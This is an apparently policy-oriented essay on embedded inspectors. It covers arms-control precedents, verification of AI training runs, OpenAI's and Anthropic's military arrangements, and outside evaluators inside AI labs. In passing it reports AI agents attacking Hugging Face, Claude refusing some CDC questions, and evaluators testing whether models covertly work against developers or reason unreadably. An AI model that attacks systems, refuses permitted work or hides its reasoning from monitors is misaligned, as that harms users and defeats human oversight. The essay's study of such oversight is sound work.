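INF portal monitoring ended on schedule at midnight on 31 May 2001, under an agreement described in the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed*. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, until it expired in December 2009. The Arms Control Association reported in 2001 that Russia had a matching right to continuous monitoring in the United States but had not used it.

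Inspectors at one factory's gate learn nothing about other factories. The United States later accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty with a cruise missile from a different manufacturer, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Inspectors at Votkinsk would not have seen that missile even if they had stayed.

### American monitors in Russian uranium plants

In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian warheads. Russia would first dilute it into low-enriched uranium, which can fuel power stations but not bombs. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), a report from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, put Russia's expected income at about $12 billion over 20 years. *HEU Transparency Program*, a paper from Argonne National Laboratory, explains that the agreement's designers wanted to avoid the rigid verification of earlier treaties. They called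 their checks "transparency measures", which officials negotiated plant by plant.

This took years, and about a third of the uranium Russia had delivered by the end of 1998 was shipped before the measures were in place at the plants. The US government had accepted this because it wanted bomb material out of Russia quickly. In October 1996 Russia agreed to stronger monitoring in return for a $100 million US advance on future deliveries.

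American monitors eventually worked at four plants, all in closed cities. The table shows the arrangements in 1999.

| Plant | Work on the uranium | American access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mayak, in Ozersk | Cut weapon parts into metal chips and turned them into purified oxide | Up to six visits a year |
| Siberian Chemical Enterprise, in Seversk | Every step, from weapon parts to diluted uranium | Up to six visits a year |
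| Electrochemical Plant, in Zelenogorsk | Turned oxide into gas and diluted it | Up to six visits a year |
| Ural plant, in Novouralsk | Diluted the gas | Permanent office from August 1996, with daily access |

A visit could last five days, and the Americans had to announce it 30 working days ahead, which gave the plant six weeks to prepare. The Americans could spend at most 30 days a year at each of the first three plants. At Novouralsk, two to four monitors usually lived near the plant and rotated every two months.

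The monitors put American seals on containers, copied Russian accounting records and measured enrichment, the share of the uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. From 1997 they had portable detectors for this, but the Americans were not certified to work in Russian plants, so Russian technicians operated the detectors while the Americans watched. At Novouralsk the monitors could also ask for samples from the pipes up to four times a year. The 11 samples they had by October 1998 confirmed that the plant was diluting weapons-grade uranium when the technicians took them.

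The Americans wanted a machine to monitor the plant the rest of the time. *Transparency* (Benton, Decman and Leich, 2005) describes how it worked. Where the plant diluted the uranium, one pipe carried weapons-grade gas, another carried gas with very little enrichment, and a third carried away the mixture. Detectors measured the enrichment in each pipe from the gamma rays. To measure the flow, the machine fired neutrons at the passing gas through a shutter that opened and closed every ten seconds. The neutrons split a few uranium atoms, and detectors downstream timed the arrival of the fragments. On the weapons-grade pipe, the shutter also stayed closed for every other ten-minute period. If the same pattern appeared in the pipe carrying the mixture, the monitors knew that the weapons-grade uranium had gone into the mixture.

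Installation at Novouralsk came two years late, in early 1999. Russia insisted on licensing the machine first, and Russian officials worried about how the Americans would use its data. The other two diluting plants got theirs in 2003 and 2004, so continuous monitoring of all the dilution began 11 years after the agreement was signed. The Soviet objection to CargoScan's magnetic tape was probably similar. In both cases the host had already let foreigners watch in person, but objected to a machine that kept a record they could take home and study.

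The monitors had no access to the plants where Russia took warheads apart. At Mayak and Seversk they saw sealed containers of weapon parts, and later metal chips, but by 1999 they had not seen the parts being cut into chips, because the shape of the parts was secret. The US Department of Energy suggested covering the parts with a shroud while monitors were present. Mayak was interested, but the Russian ministry had not approved the idea when GAO reported.

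The Americans therefore had to infer that the chips came from warheads. Russia had an estimated 1,270 tonnes of highly enriched uranium at the end of 1994, some of which had never been in a weapon, and the machines on the pipes could not detect a batch's origin. This was a serious problem for anyone who wanted to count destroyed warheads, though it hardly mattered for keeping bomb material away from thieves, because any 500 tonnes would do.

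In 1997 the monitors found one cylinder of uranium that failed to meet the agreement's requirements, and the United States refused to accept it under the deal. The American buyer later paid for it under a separate contract. This is slight evidence that the checks worked, but it is a poor guide to what a determined cheat could have done.

According to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *US-Russia Partnership Reaches Key Milestone in Converting Russian Nuclear Weapons*, Americans had made 359 monitoring visits as the programme neared its end. When the last shipment left Russia in late 2013, Russia had diluted the full 500 tonnes, enough for about 20,000 weapons according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Last HEU-LEU program shipment to leave Russia* (2013). The deliveries earned Russia billions of dollars, which gave it a strong reason to accept the monitors. An AI agreement that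 only restricted the two sides would give neither of them a similar reason to accept monitoring.

### ZTE's American compliance team

The United States later placed monitors in a Chinese company by threatening its supplies. The company, ZTE, made telecommunications equipment and depended heavily on American chips. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to illegally sending American technology to Iran, and a federal court in Texas put it on probation under a court-appointed monitor. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department concluded that ZTE had lied about punishing the employees involved. The department banned American firms from supplying ZTE, which halted its main operations within weeks.

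Under a settlement that June, ZTE paid $1 billion and placed another $400 million in escrow, which it would lose if it broke the terms. It also had to replace its board and senior managers. For ten years, it had to pay for a team of compliance coordinators, chosen by the Commerce Department and answerable to it, who would monitor in real time whether ZTE followed American export law. The department suspended the supply ban for the same ten years, so it could restore the ban if the coordinators reported a breach.

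There is little public evidence of the team's effect. The Commerce Department has not publicly reimposed the ban, which could mean that ZTE complied, that the team missed something, or that Washington preferred not to act. In 2022 the judge in Texas found that ZTE had violated its probation through a visa fraud scheme, but he let the probation end without a further penalty. Federal prosecutors in Georgia had brought the underlying case, which concerned visas rather than exports, so it is a poor test of the coordinators' work.

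In terms of the inspection game, ZTE faced an enormous penalty, so even a modest chance of detection might have deterred it. The arrangement was also one-sided, with no Chinese team inside an American company. Washington could attach a similar condition to licences for AI chips, but the threat weakens as Chinese firms find other suppliers. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Bessent has spoken of a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200, the best processor Chinese buyers can get under licence. He thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own. If he is right, the United States still has some leverage, but a Chinese AI company might well choose slower chips over hosting an American team.

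### What carries over to AI

Inspectors at Votkinsk could ignore anything too small to hold a missile, but a model's weights can leave a data centre on a drive in someone's pocket or through a network cable. At ten gigabits a second, a terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes to send. Inspectors could monitor the cable and have both sides limit its speed. At one megabit a second, the same transfer would take about three months, long enough for someone to notice. This could work for a vault that stores weights, if guards also search people for drives, but a data centre that serves millions of users needs a much faster connection.

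The 20-centimetre difference is worth imitating because it let inspectors tell the legal missile from the banned one by measuring it, without judging what it was for. Partners in an AI programme could create such a difference when they build the site. Large training runs normally need thousands of chips to exchange results constantly over very fast links, whereas a model can usually answer users' questions on a small group of chips. If the partners agreed to put only slow links between groups of chips in certain halls, an inspector could check the cables without reading any code. Researchers keep finding ways to train over slower connections, so the partners would have to revise the limit, perhaps every year.

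Inspectors with managed access to a data centre would have to verify several things without exposing the host's methods. The easiest to verify is that the hall holds only the declared chips, because inspectors can read serial numbers and seal the racks, much as the Americans sealed uranium containers.

It is harder to prove that a training run was the one the host declared. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in which the developer saves copies of the weights at intervals during the run and gives the inspector a hash of each. The inspector later picks a few intervals at random and has the training between the saved copies repeated on a computer that both sides trust. If the results match, the declared data and code produced those weights. If the host falsified 100 of 1,000 intervals, repeating ten would take about 1 per cent of the original computing and have a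 65 per cent chance of including at least one false interval. The partners would have to agree on how close a match must be, since repeated runs can differ slightly, and on how to build a computer that neither could tamper with.

This would reveal the data that went into a model but not its owner's plans for it. To check how the model is used, an inspector would need regular access to the places where people use it, which armed forces are unlikely to give a rival.

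The inspector would also have to confirm that the model in use is the one that passed the safety tests. One way is to put the same random questions to both copies and compare the answers, with the trusted computer reporting only whether they match. Like the shroud over the weapon parts, this lets the inspector check what happens to a secret object without seeing it.

A laboratory is harder to shield than a data centre because the secret may be an idea. An inspector who glances at a whiteboard could learn a better way of training models, and shrouding equipment would not stop them from overhearing a conversation in a corridor. Rivals would probably have to keep inspectors out of the research offices and rely on interviews.

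The long waits for the American scanner and the uranium machines give partners another reason to send people before the devices are ready. Inspectors would also need fallback rights like Peterson's in case the host disputes a device.

### Proposals for inspectors and joint projects

In November 2025 the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic, published a draft international agreement. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that capped the size of training runs and banned research that could lead to superintelligence. Members would move all but their smallest groups of AI chips into registered facilities, where a new coalition body would check how the chips were used. The body would also interview researchers and could keep embedded auditors in risky organisations,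 such as former AI laboratories. Few other proposals give resident inspectors a role inside AI organisations.

The coalition would have UNSCOM's staffing problem, since the leading companies and their governments employ most of the people who can recognise forbidden research. The auditors would also struggle to detect research that needs few chips, because three people can work out a better training method just by talking. MIRI's team would presumably reply that a cap on computing limits what such people can do with a better method, which is true as long as the cap is low enough to offset their improvements.

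Politics is a bigger obstacle. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Under MIRI's draft, the two governments would also have nothing to build or sell together, so its appeal depends on both believing that the danger is greater than what they would give up.

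William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, proposed a joint project instead. Their model is Intelsat, the consortium that the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Countries invested in it in return for votes, and the United States held the most. In the AI version, the United States would lead the development of advanced AI, and other countries would be part-owners of the project.

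MacAskill and Hadshar focus mainly on who would own and govern the project rather than on placing inspectors in it. A vote lets a member object to a plan but does not show whether the laboratory is following it. Members would also need staff inside the laboratory, and the agreement would have to reserve posts for those staff.

Comsat, an American company, was both Intelsat's largest shareholder and its manager, and other members resented this until Intelsat got an international management in the 1970s. In an AI project, all the important decisions could be made before the partners had renegotiated anything. The Soviet Union also stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival system. An American-led AI project could easily lead China to do the same, in which case the Intelsat model would help with monitoring among allies but not between the two leading rivals.

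In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend speeding up work on verification technology ahead of any treaty, so that "mutually distrustful parties" can make agreements. They also want the United States to extend its lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. The two aims can be compatible, as American leverage over ZTE suggests, but Chinese officials may hesitate to admit inspectors from a country whose stated plan is to stay ahead of them.

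### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI, but so far they have not publicly agreed to any inspections. In September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, along with the incident channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report.

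Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. He also expected the channel to need dedicated technical staff, who he said could work in each country's own AI safety institute. Under that arrangement, they would not be embedded with the other side. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

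Bessent gave a slightly fuller account on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Each side could do this by handing over a document about its methods, without letting the other watch a test or see the results.

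Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described afterwards. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), published by the Chinese state outlet Global Times, reports that Xi called for AI to remain always under human control, which is broader and does not mention military decisions. According to TechRadar, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Inspectors would have neither an agreed text to work from nor a measurement like the one at Votkinsk.

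The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a real change for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China win. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details, however, of what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had tightened the rules on remote access to advanced chips, and China had threatened countermeasures.

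The exchange of testing practices is probably the easiest place to start embedding people. Each government could invite two or three of the other's specialists to watch a safety test on an older model that holds few secrets. The visitors would learn little about the host's best systems, but both sides could practise escorting visitors, giving notice and handling disputes over equipment before the stakes were high. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

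## Embedded staff in military AI work

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to let the US Department of War use its models on classified networks, with OpenAI engineers and safety researchers helping to keep that use within certain limits. OpenAI is the sending party and the department is the host, so the party being monitored also decides who may enter its facilities.

### What OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed

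OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out three uses of the company's technology: mass surveillance inside the United States, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI relies on four safeguards to prevent these uses.

The models run only in cloud data centres, not on devices such as a drone's own computer. OpenAI also keeps control of its "safety stack", the protective software around a model, which includes classifiers that look for forbidden uses. OpenAI runs and updates these classifiers. The contract limits what the department may do. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop".

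OpenAI is confident that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons under this deal, because such weapons would need the model on board. That is true of a drone that has to go on fighting after it loses its radio link, but a model in a data centre could still pick targets for a weapon that stays connected. The cloud rule does not prevent this use, so preventing it depends largely on the contract.

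The contract is looser than OpenAI's red lines. The department may use the models for "all lawful purposes", but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department writes its own policy and could relax it. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so later changes would not affect it. The wording OpenAI has published only partly supports this. It gives the date of the department's directive on autonomous weapons, 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control has no date. Other parts of the contract may settle whether later policy changes would apply.

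The two sides added to the surveillance terms on 2 March. The first version ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which seemed to allow monitoring with some constraints. The new text bars the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial brokers. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

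The addition closes a gap, but it makes a breach depend on intent. If an analyst searching foreign messages also picks up those of 10,000 Americans, an OpenAI researcher who sees the search still has to work out whether the analyst intended that.

### What the cleared staff could see

OpenAI does not explain what "in the loop" means. Its announcement says that the engineers will help the government and the researchers will "help improve systems over time". It does not say which records these staff may open or who they report to. The following account is therefore inferred from the work they would have to do.

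Engineers who repair faults normally need to read some of what users typed and how the model answered. Researchers who maintain the classifiers need to know what the classifiers flagged and, if possible, what they missed. OpenAI also says the system's design lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. If so, some record of actual use must reach OpenAI's staff, who need clearances to see it on a secret network. OpenAI's claim is the best reason to think that the cleared staff see more than a technical help desk would.

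Classifiers make mistakes, so somebody has to review the requests they flag. Suppose military users send 100,000 requests a day, of which one breaks the terms. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of breaches and wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand would raise about 100 false alarms a day, usually along with the real one. The true volume of classified requests is secret, but the department's unclassified AI platform, GenAI.mil, passed a million users within two months, according to *OpenAI Reaches Classified AI Deployment Deal With DOW* (Smith, 2026).

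Even a complete record of requests shows little of what happens next. If an officer asks the model to rank 50 buildings by military value, the researcher sees the list but not how carefully anyone reviews it. OpenAI's announcement does not give its staff line posts like the Australians' at Pine Gap, although an engineer who sits with a military unit might overhear a good deal.

### Who grants the clearance

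The government grants security clearances and can suspend or withdraw them. Companies need their own clearance too. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing the company for top secret work. An employee who loses a clearance can usually appeal within the government, but judges rarely second-guess the decision. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance.

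An official who finds an OpenAI researcher troublesome may not need to revoke the researcher's clearance. A clearance only makes someone eligible to see secrets. The person also needs a reason to know the particular secret, and whoever runs a military project generally decides whether there is one. The researcher could keep the clearance but lose access to the project if it moves into a restricted compartment. OpenAI's published terms include no right to have someone present in each project, and no promise of a quick replacement if the department removes a person.

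### Reporting misuse to the company

Under the ordinary rules for classified information, a researcher who finds a clear breach may discuss it only with people who have the right clearance and a need to know, and only in a place or on a system approved for secrets. She could probably tell a cleared manager at OpenAI who works on the same contract. She could not email the chief executive or describe the case to the company's safety team if they lack access.

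Federal law protects employees of defence contractors from reprisals if they report certain abuses to recipients such as an inspector general, a member of Congress or a responsible manager at their own company. It does not entitle them to share classified information with someone who lacks clearance. The law mainly covers reports of lawbreaking, waste and danger to the public, so it might not protect a researcher who reports a use that is lawful but crosses one of OpenAI's red lines.

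A company in this position should have at least one senior executive and one lawyer who are cleared for all the work its models do and have the authority to act on what they hear. Otherwise, staff who know about a breach may never be able to tell anyone who can respond to it. OpenAI may have arranged this privately.

OpenAI's quickest response would be to block the type of request it considers forbidden, which it could in principle do because it controls the classifiers. It could also complain to the department. A working group of AI companies, cloud providers and officials, which the department planned in March, might discuss general problems, but a company would be unlikely to raise a secret breach in front of its competitors.

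OpenAI says it could also end the contract if the department violated the terms, "as with any contract". Like Australia's right to withdraw its consent to Pine Gap, this is a blunt remedy. OpenAI might have to prove the breach with evidence that its own lawyers cannot read. The department might also resist. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, to make the company supply its model without restrictions.

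### Anthropic's two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024, and the defence department had a special version, Claude Gov, from March 2025. BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push* reports that military staff largely used Claude through software from Palantir, a data analysis company. Anthropic's terms allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

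In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. He told the department that the limits came from knowing how the models fail, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

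The argument from reliability is strong for weapons, since the maker of a product often knows best what it can't safely do, but it is weaker for surveillance. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but its main worry seems to have been that AI would make lawful surveillance too effective. This is a judgement about what the law should be, and officials could reasonably say that they or Congress should make it.

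A senior Pentagon official said the department would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful military use (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic says the Pentagon's supply chain risk label will have less business impact than feared*). The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, made the fullest case for this position in a court brief. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. A commander who has planned an operation around a model does need to know that it will work during the operation.

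Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said that Anthropic had demanded an "approval role" in operations. He later said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to telephone for permission, in real time, to make an exception to a red line. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, found no evidence that the company had sought any operational role beyond its usage policy. Both descriptions may be fair, because Anthropic saw an exception by telephone as softening a fixed ban, while an officer with missiles on the way would have heard it as having to ask a company's permission to shoot.

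### The question about Venezuela

Anthropic had rules but almost no way to check compliance with them. According to Lin, nobody disputes that it could not see the department's requests to Claude, or change or shut down a model already in use. Claude Gov gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores. The court described the usage policy as a "purely contractual limit". OpenAI's arrangement is very different, if it works as the company describes.

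| | Anthropic, before the dispute | OpenAI, from February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on use | Two outright bans | All lawful purposes, with limits partly tied to law and department policy |
| Control over a model in use | None | Runs and updates its own safety software |
| Sight of actual use | No direct view | Claims it can verify its red lines, with few details |
| Company staff | Supplied the model and answered the department's requests | Cleared engineers and researchers "in the loop" |

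A company that cannot directly see how its AI is used has to ask someone who can. On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. BGR, citing Semafor, says that an Anthropic employee then asked a senior Palantir executive about their platform's role in the operation. Michael described this as Anthropic's leadership questioning a use that its contract clearly permitted. He wrote that it raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

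Accounts of the question differ. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei said in February that the company had never objected to a particular military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the department's record does not show whether the executive was worried about morality, law or Claude's ability to do the job. Michael identified no step Anthropic took to stop the use, and Amodei had told the department before it acted that he had no objection. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the government's evidence more strongly, as an assertion by Anthropic that a potential operation would violate its terms. The public evidence supports the claim that there was some kind of inquiry, but it is too thin to establish a refusal.

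Either way, a supplier tried to find out how the military had used its product, and the military counted this against the supplier. An inspector's job requires asking such questions. If one inquiry to a contractor can be a reason to exclude the supplier, OpenAI's cleared researchers have a motive to ask very carefully, or to wait for someone to volunteer the information.

### Two courts and a warning to the next supplier

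Anthropic refused the department's final demand on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply chain risk, which the government usually does only to firms tied to foreign adversaries. The department formally applied the label on 3 March under two laws, so two courts reviewed it.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for public criticism, and that the first law requires a risk of sabotage or something similar. The department had by then conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other model whose workings people can't fully inspect. She also noted that on 4 March, a day after the formal decision, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile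 with a real fear of sabotage.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the second law on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority read that law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops working for the government, whatever the motive. Anthropic said it had no remote switch. The judges replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department can't use old versions for ever. They also cited Claude's refusal in 2025 to answer some questions from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Lin had given the refusal little weight, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

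The exclusion therefore stands for now. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

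The ruling also matters to OpenAI, which runs software that can block the department's requests and can update that software itself. Lin found that Anthropic had no such power over a model in use. The majority's reading of the law would seem to fit OpenAI's safeguards at least as well as Anthropic's training. The department accepted those safeguards in a contract, which makes action against OpenAI unlikely while the two are on good terms. But Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. An OpenAI researcher deciding whether to report a doubtful use knows that her employer may face that risk if she does.

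Amodei was harsher about OpenAI's safeguards, calling them "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He was writing as a competitor within hours of losing the Pentagon's business, and Gold reports that he later apologised for the memo. There is so far no public evidence to show whether he was right, such as a case in which OpenAI's cleared staff found a breach and the department corrected it.

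### Executives in uniform

In June 2025 the US Army also commissioned four senior technologists as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI who was advising another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. They were to serve part-time as advisers and could keep their civilian jobs.

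The posts let each side learn about the other. The executives hear which problems the Army cannot solve, how it buys software and what it may want next. The Army gets candid advice from people who know what the products can do and can tell an official when a salesman is exaggerating. But an adviser sees only the problems the Army brings to him, and he serves the Army as an officer while in uniform. He is a poor monitor for his company because passing on what he learns could be a crime. The Army would also struggle to use him to monitor his company, since he has strong reasons to protect the company's secrets and share price.

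Critics objected that the officers' companies sell to the military or hope to. OpenAI won a Pentagon contract that same month. Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own financial interests, and the Army said it would keep the four away from business involving their employers. These safeguards address the obvious conflict, in which an officer helps choose his own company's product, but they do less to stop officers from using general knowledge of the Army's plans when they return to their companies. For example, an officer might learn that the Army will need a certain kind of software in two years.

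The Army argues that reservists have always had civilian employers and that it would otherwise lack such expertise. A surgeon in the Reserve may also work for a hospital that treats soldiers, but rarely helps to shape the Army's plans for buying hospitals. This objection seems strong enough to justify publishing each officer's projects and recusals, but not to show that any of the four did anything wrong.

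The Army also places soldiers in companies. Under its Training With Industry programme, they spend about a year working in a company to learn commercial methods, then return to a related military job. An officer placed in an AI company would see how its engineers test a model and how often they overrule a bad result, which could help the department judge the company's later promises that a product was safe. The company would presumably show the officer less if it expected them to report back.

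### AUKUS and NATO

Allies mix their national teams more freely in military AI work. Australia, Britain and the United States share advanced technology, including AI, under Pillar Two of their AUKUS security partnership. In April 2023 they held a trial in England in which drones and ground vehicles used AI to find and track military targets. The three countries exchanged models and retrained some of them while the drones were flying.

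An engineer in such a team learns where a partner's model fails, for example that it confuses a certain truck with a missile launcher, but would probably learn little about how the partner uses the model at home. The governments presented the trial as a way to develop technology faster and help their forces work together, so visiting engineers have no obvious duty to check anyone's compliance.

The three countries could still build a modest check into the work by comparing models' answers, as rivals might do to confirm which model is in use. They could use 1,000 test images and keep them secret from the people who train the models. If a partner's model changed its answers on 60 of the images without notice, the engineers its allies had embedded would have a definite fact to report, though they would still know nothing about the targets the partner was choosing.

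Many of the officers in NATO's headquarters are on loan from member states. In 2025 the alliance bought a version of Maven, Palantir's system for finding targets and planning operations, for its main military command. Officers from many countries can therefore work with the same AI system, and one in a planning post might notice that colleagues had stopped questioning its suggestions. This access covers only NATO's own copy, and a member that runs a similar system under national command can exclude allied officers.

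NATO also set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in 2022, with experts from member states, to turn its principles for responsible AI into practical standards. Writing standards is a different job from working alongside a system's users to check that they follow them, but the board could make an embedded officer's work easier by specifying what a proper human review of a target must include. The officer could then report a missing step rather than just an impression that the review was too quick.

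## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

An officer who notices a missing step can report it only if the host permits it. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated such permissions with outside researchers who would work on their premises and examine their models. The researchers come from research groups and firms rather than governments, and each company chooses whom to admit. Even so, these arrangements are the first working tests of embedded monitoring at the companies that build the most capable AI, and two governments in a jointly run programme would have to settle many of the same terms.

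### The promises of September

On 12 September, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Dario Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He also pledged that Anthropic would admit independent evaluators and give them roughly the same access as an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise that day. According to Reuters, Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

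At the end of the month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The one-page accord contains four measures, one of which is independent evaluation. Trump encouraged the companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The accord is voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding". The signatories left open who would pay the evaluators, what they could see and whom they would report to, so each company has had to negotiate these points with the evaluators it picked.

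OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Such testers typically got a model to query, a short deadline and little technical information about the model. Anthropic had gone further by October 2025. METR recorded at the time that Anthropic gave it an unredacted report on the risk that Anthropic's models might commit sabotage, a draft of the company's internal review of that report, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. METR still relied on Anthropic to decide which documents were relevant.

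### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, Reuters reported. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the neural network). Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, which means making AI behave as its developers intend, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

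Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and safety practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal what was removed. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists much the same three categories for redactions as for the information METR may not see. The overlap makes sense because six people with internal access are bound to pick up some architecture details in passing.

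METR can probably manage without customers' names, but the omission of architecture details is more serious, because a new design might let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that no person can read. An evaluator who could not see the design would have to learn of this from the model's behaviour or a colleague's remark.

METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit at this level, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the risk report that Anthropic published in August. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. Anthropic is also in talks with other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face.

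The levels let a company learn whether it can trust an evaluator before it shares its most sensitive records. A government might do the same with an ally's engineers. But evaluators at the lowest level who hope for more access have a reason to avoid upsetting the company, which can also block their reports. Anthropic has said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current review. Outsiders would find it easier to trust that decision if Anthropic published its criteria beforehand.

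### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The newsletter thezvi, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the announcements at length.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to test four claims. The claims are that training did not encourage OpenAI's models to work covertly against the company's intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that the models have not attempted it when used inside OpenAI, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. These specific claims are much easier to check than a general assurance of safety. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess.

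METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. The two have also tentatively agreed on an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, if they can settle its scope.

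Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of the tests that OpenAI uses to check its models' alignment after the main training. It cannot publish its results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both sides intend to hold a second assessment in early 2027, with broader access and lasting about eight weeks.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will help OpenAI find and fix faults during training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the "primary audience" for their findings is OpenAI's staff. They are therefore closer to secondees than to resident inspectors, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

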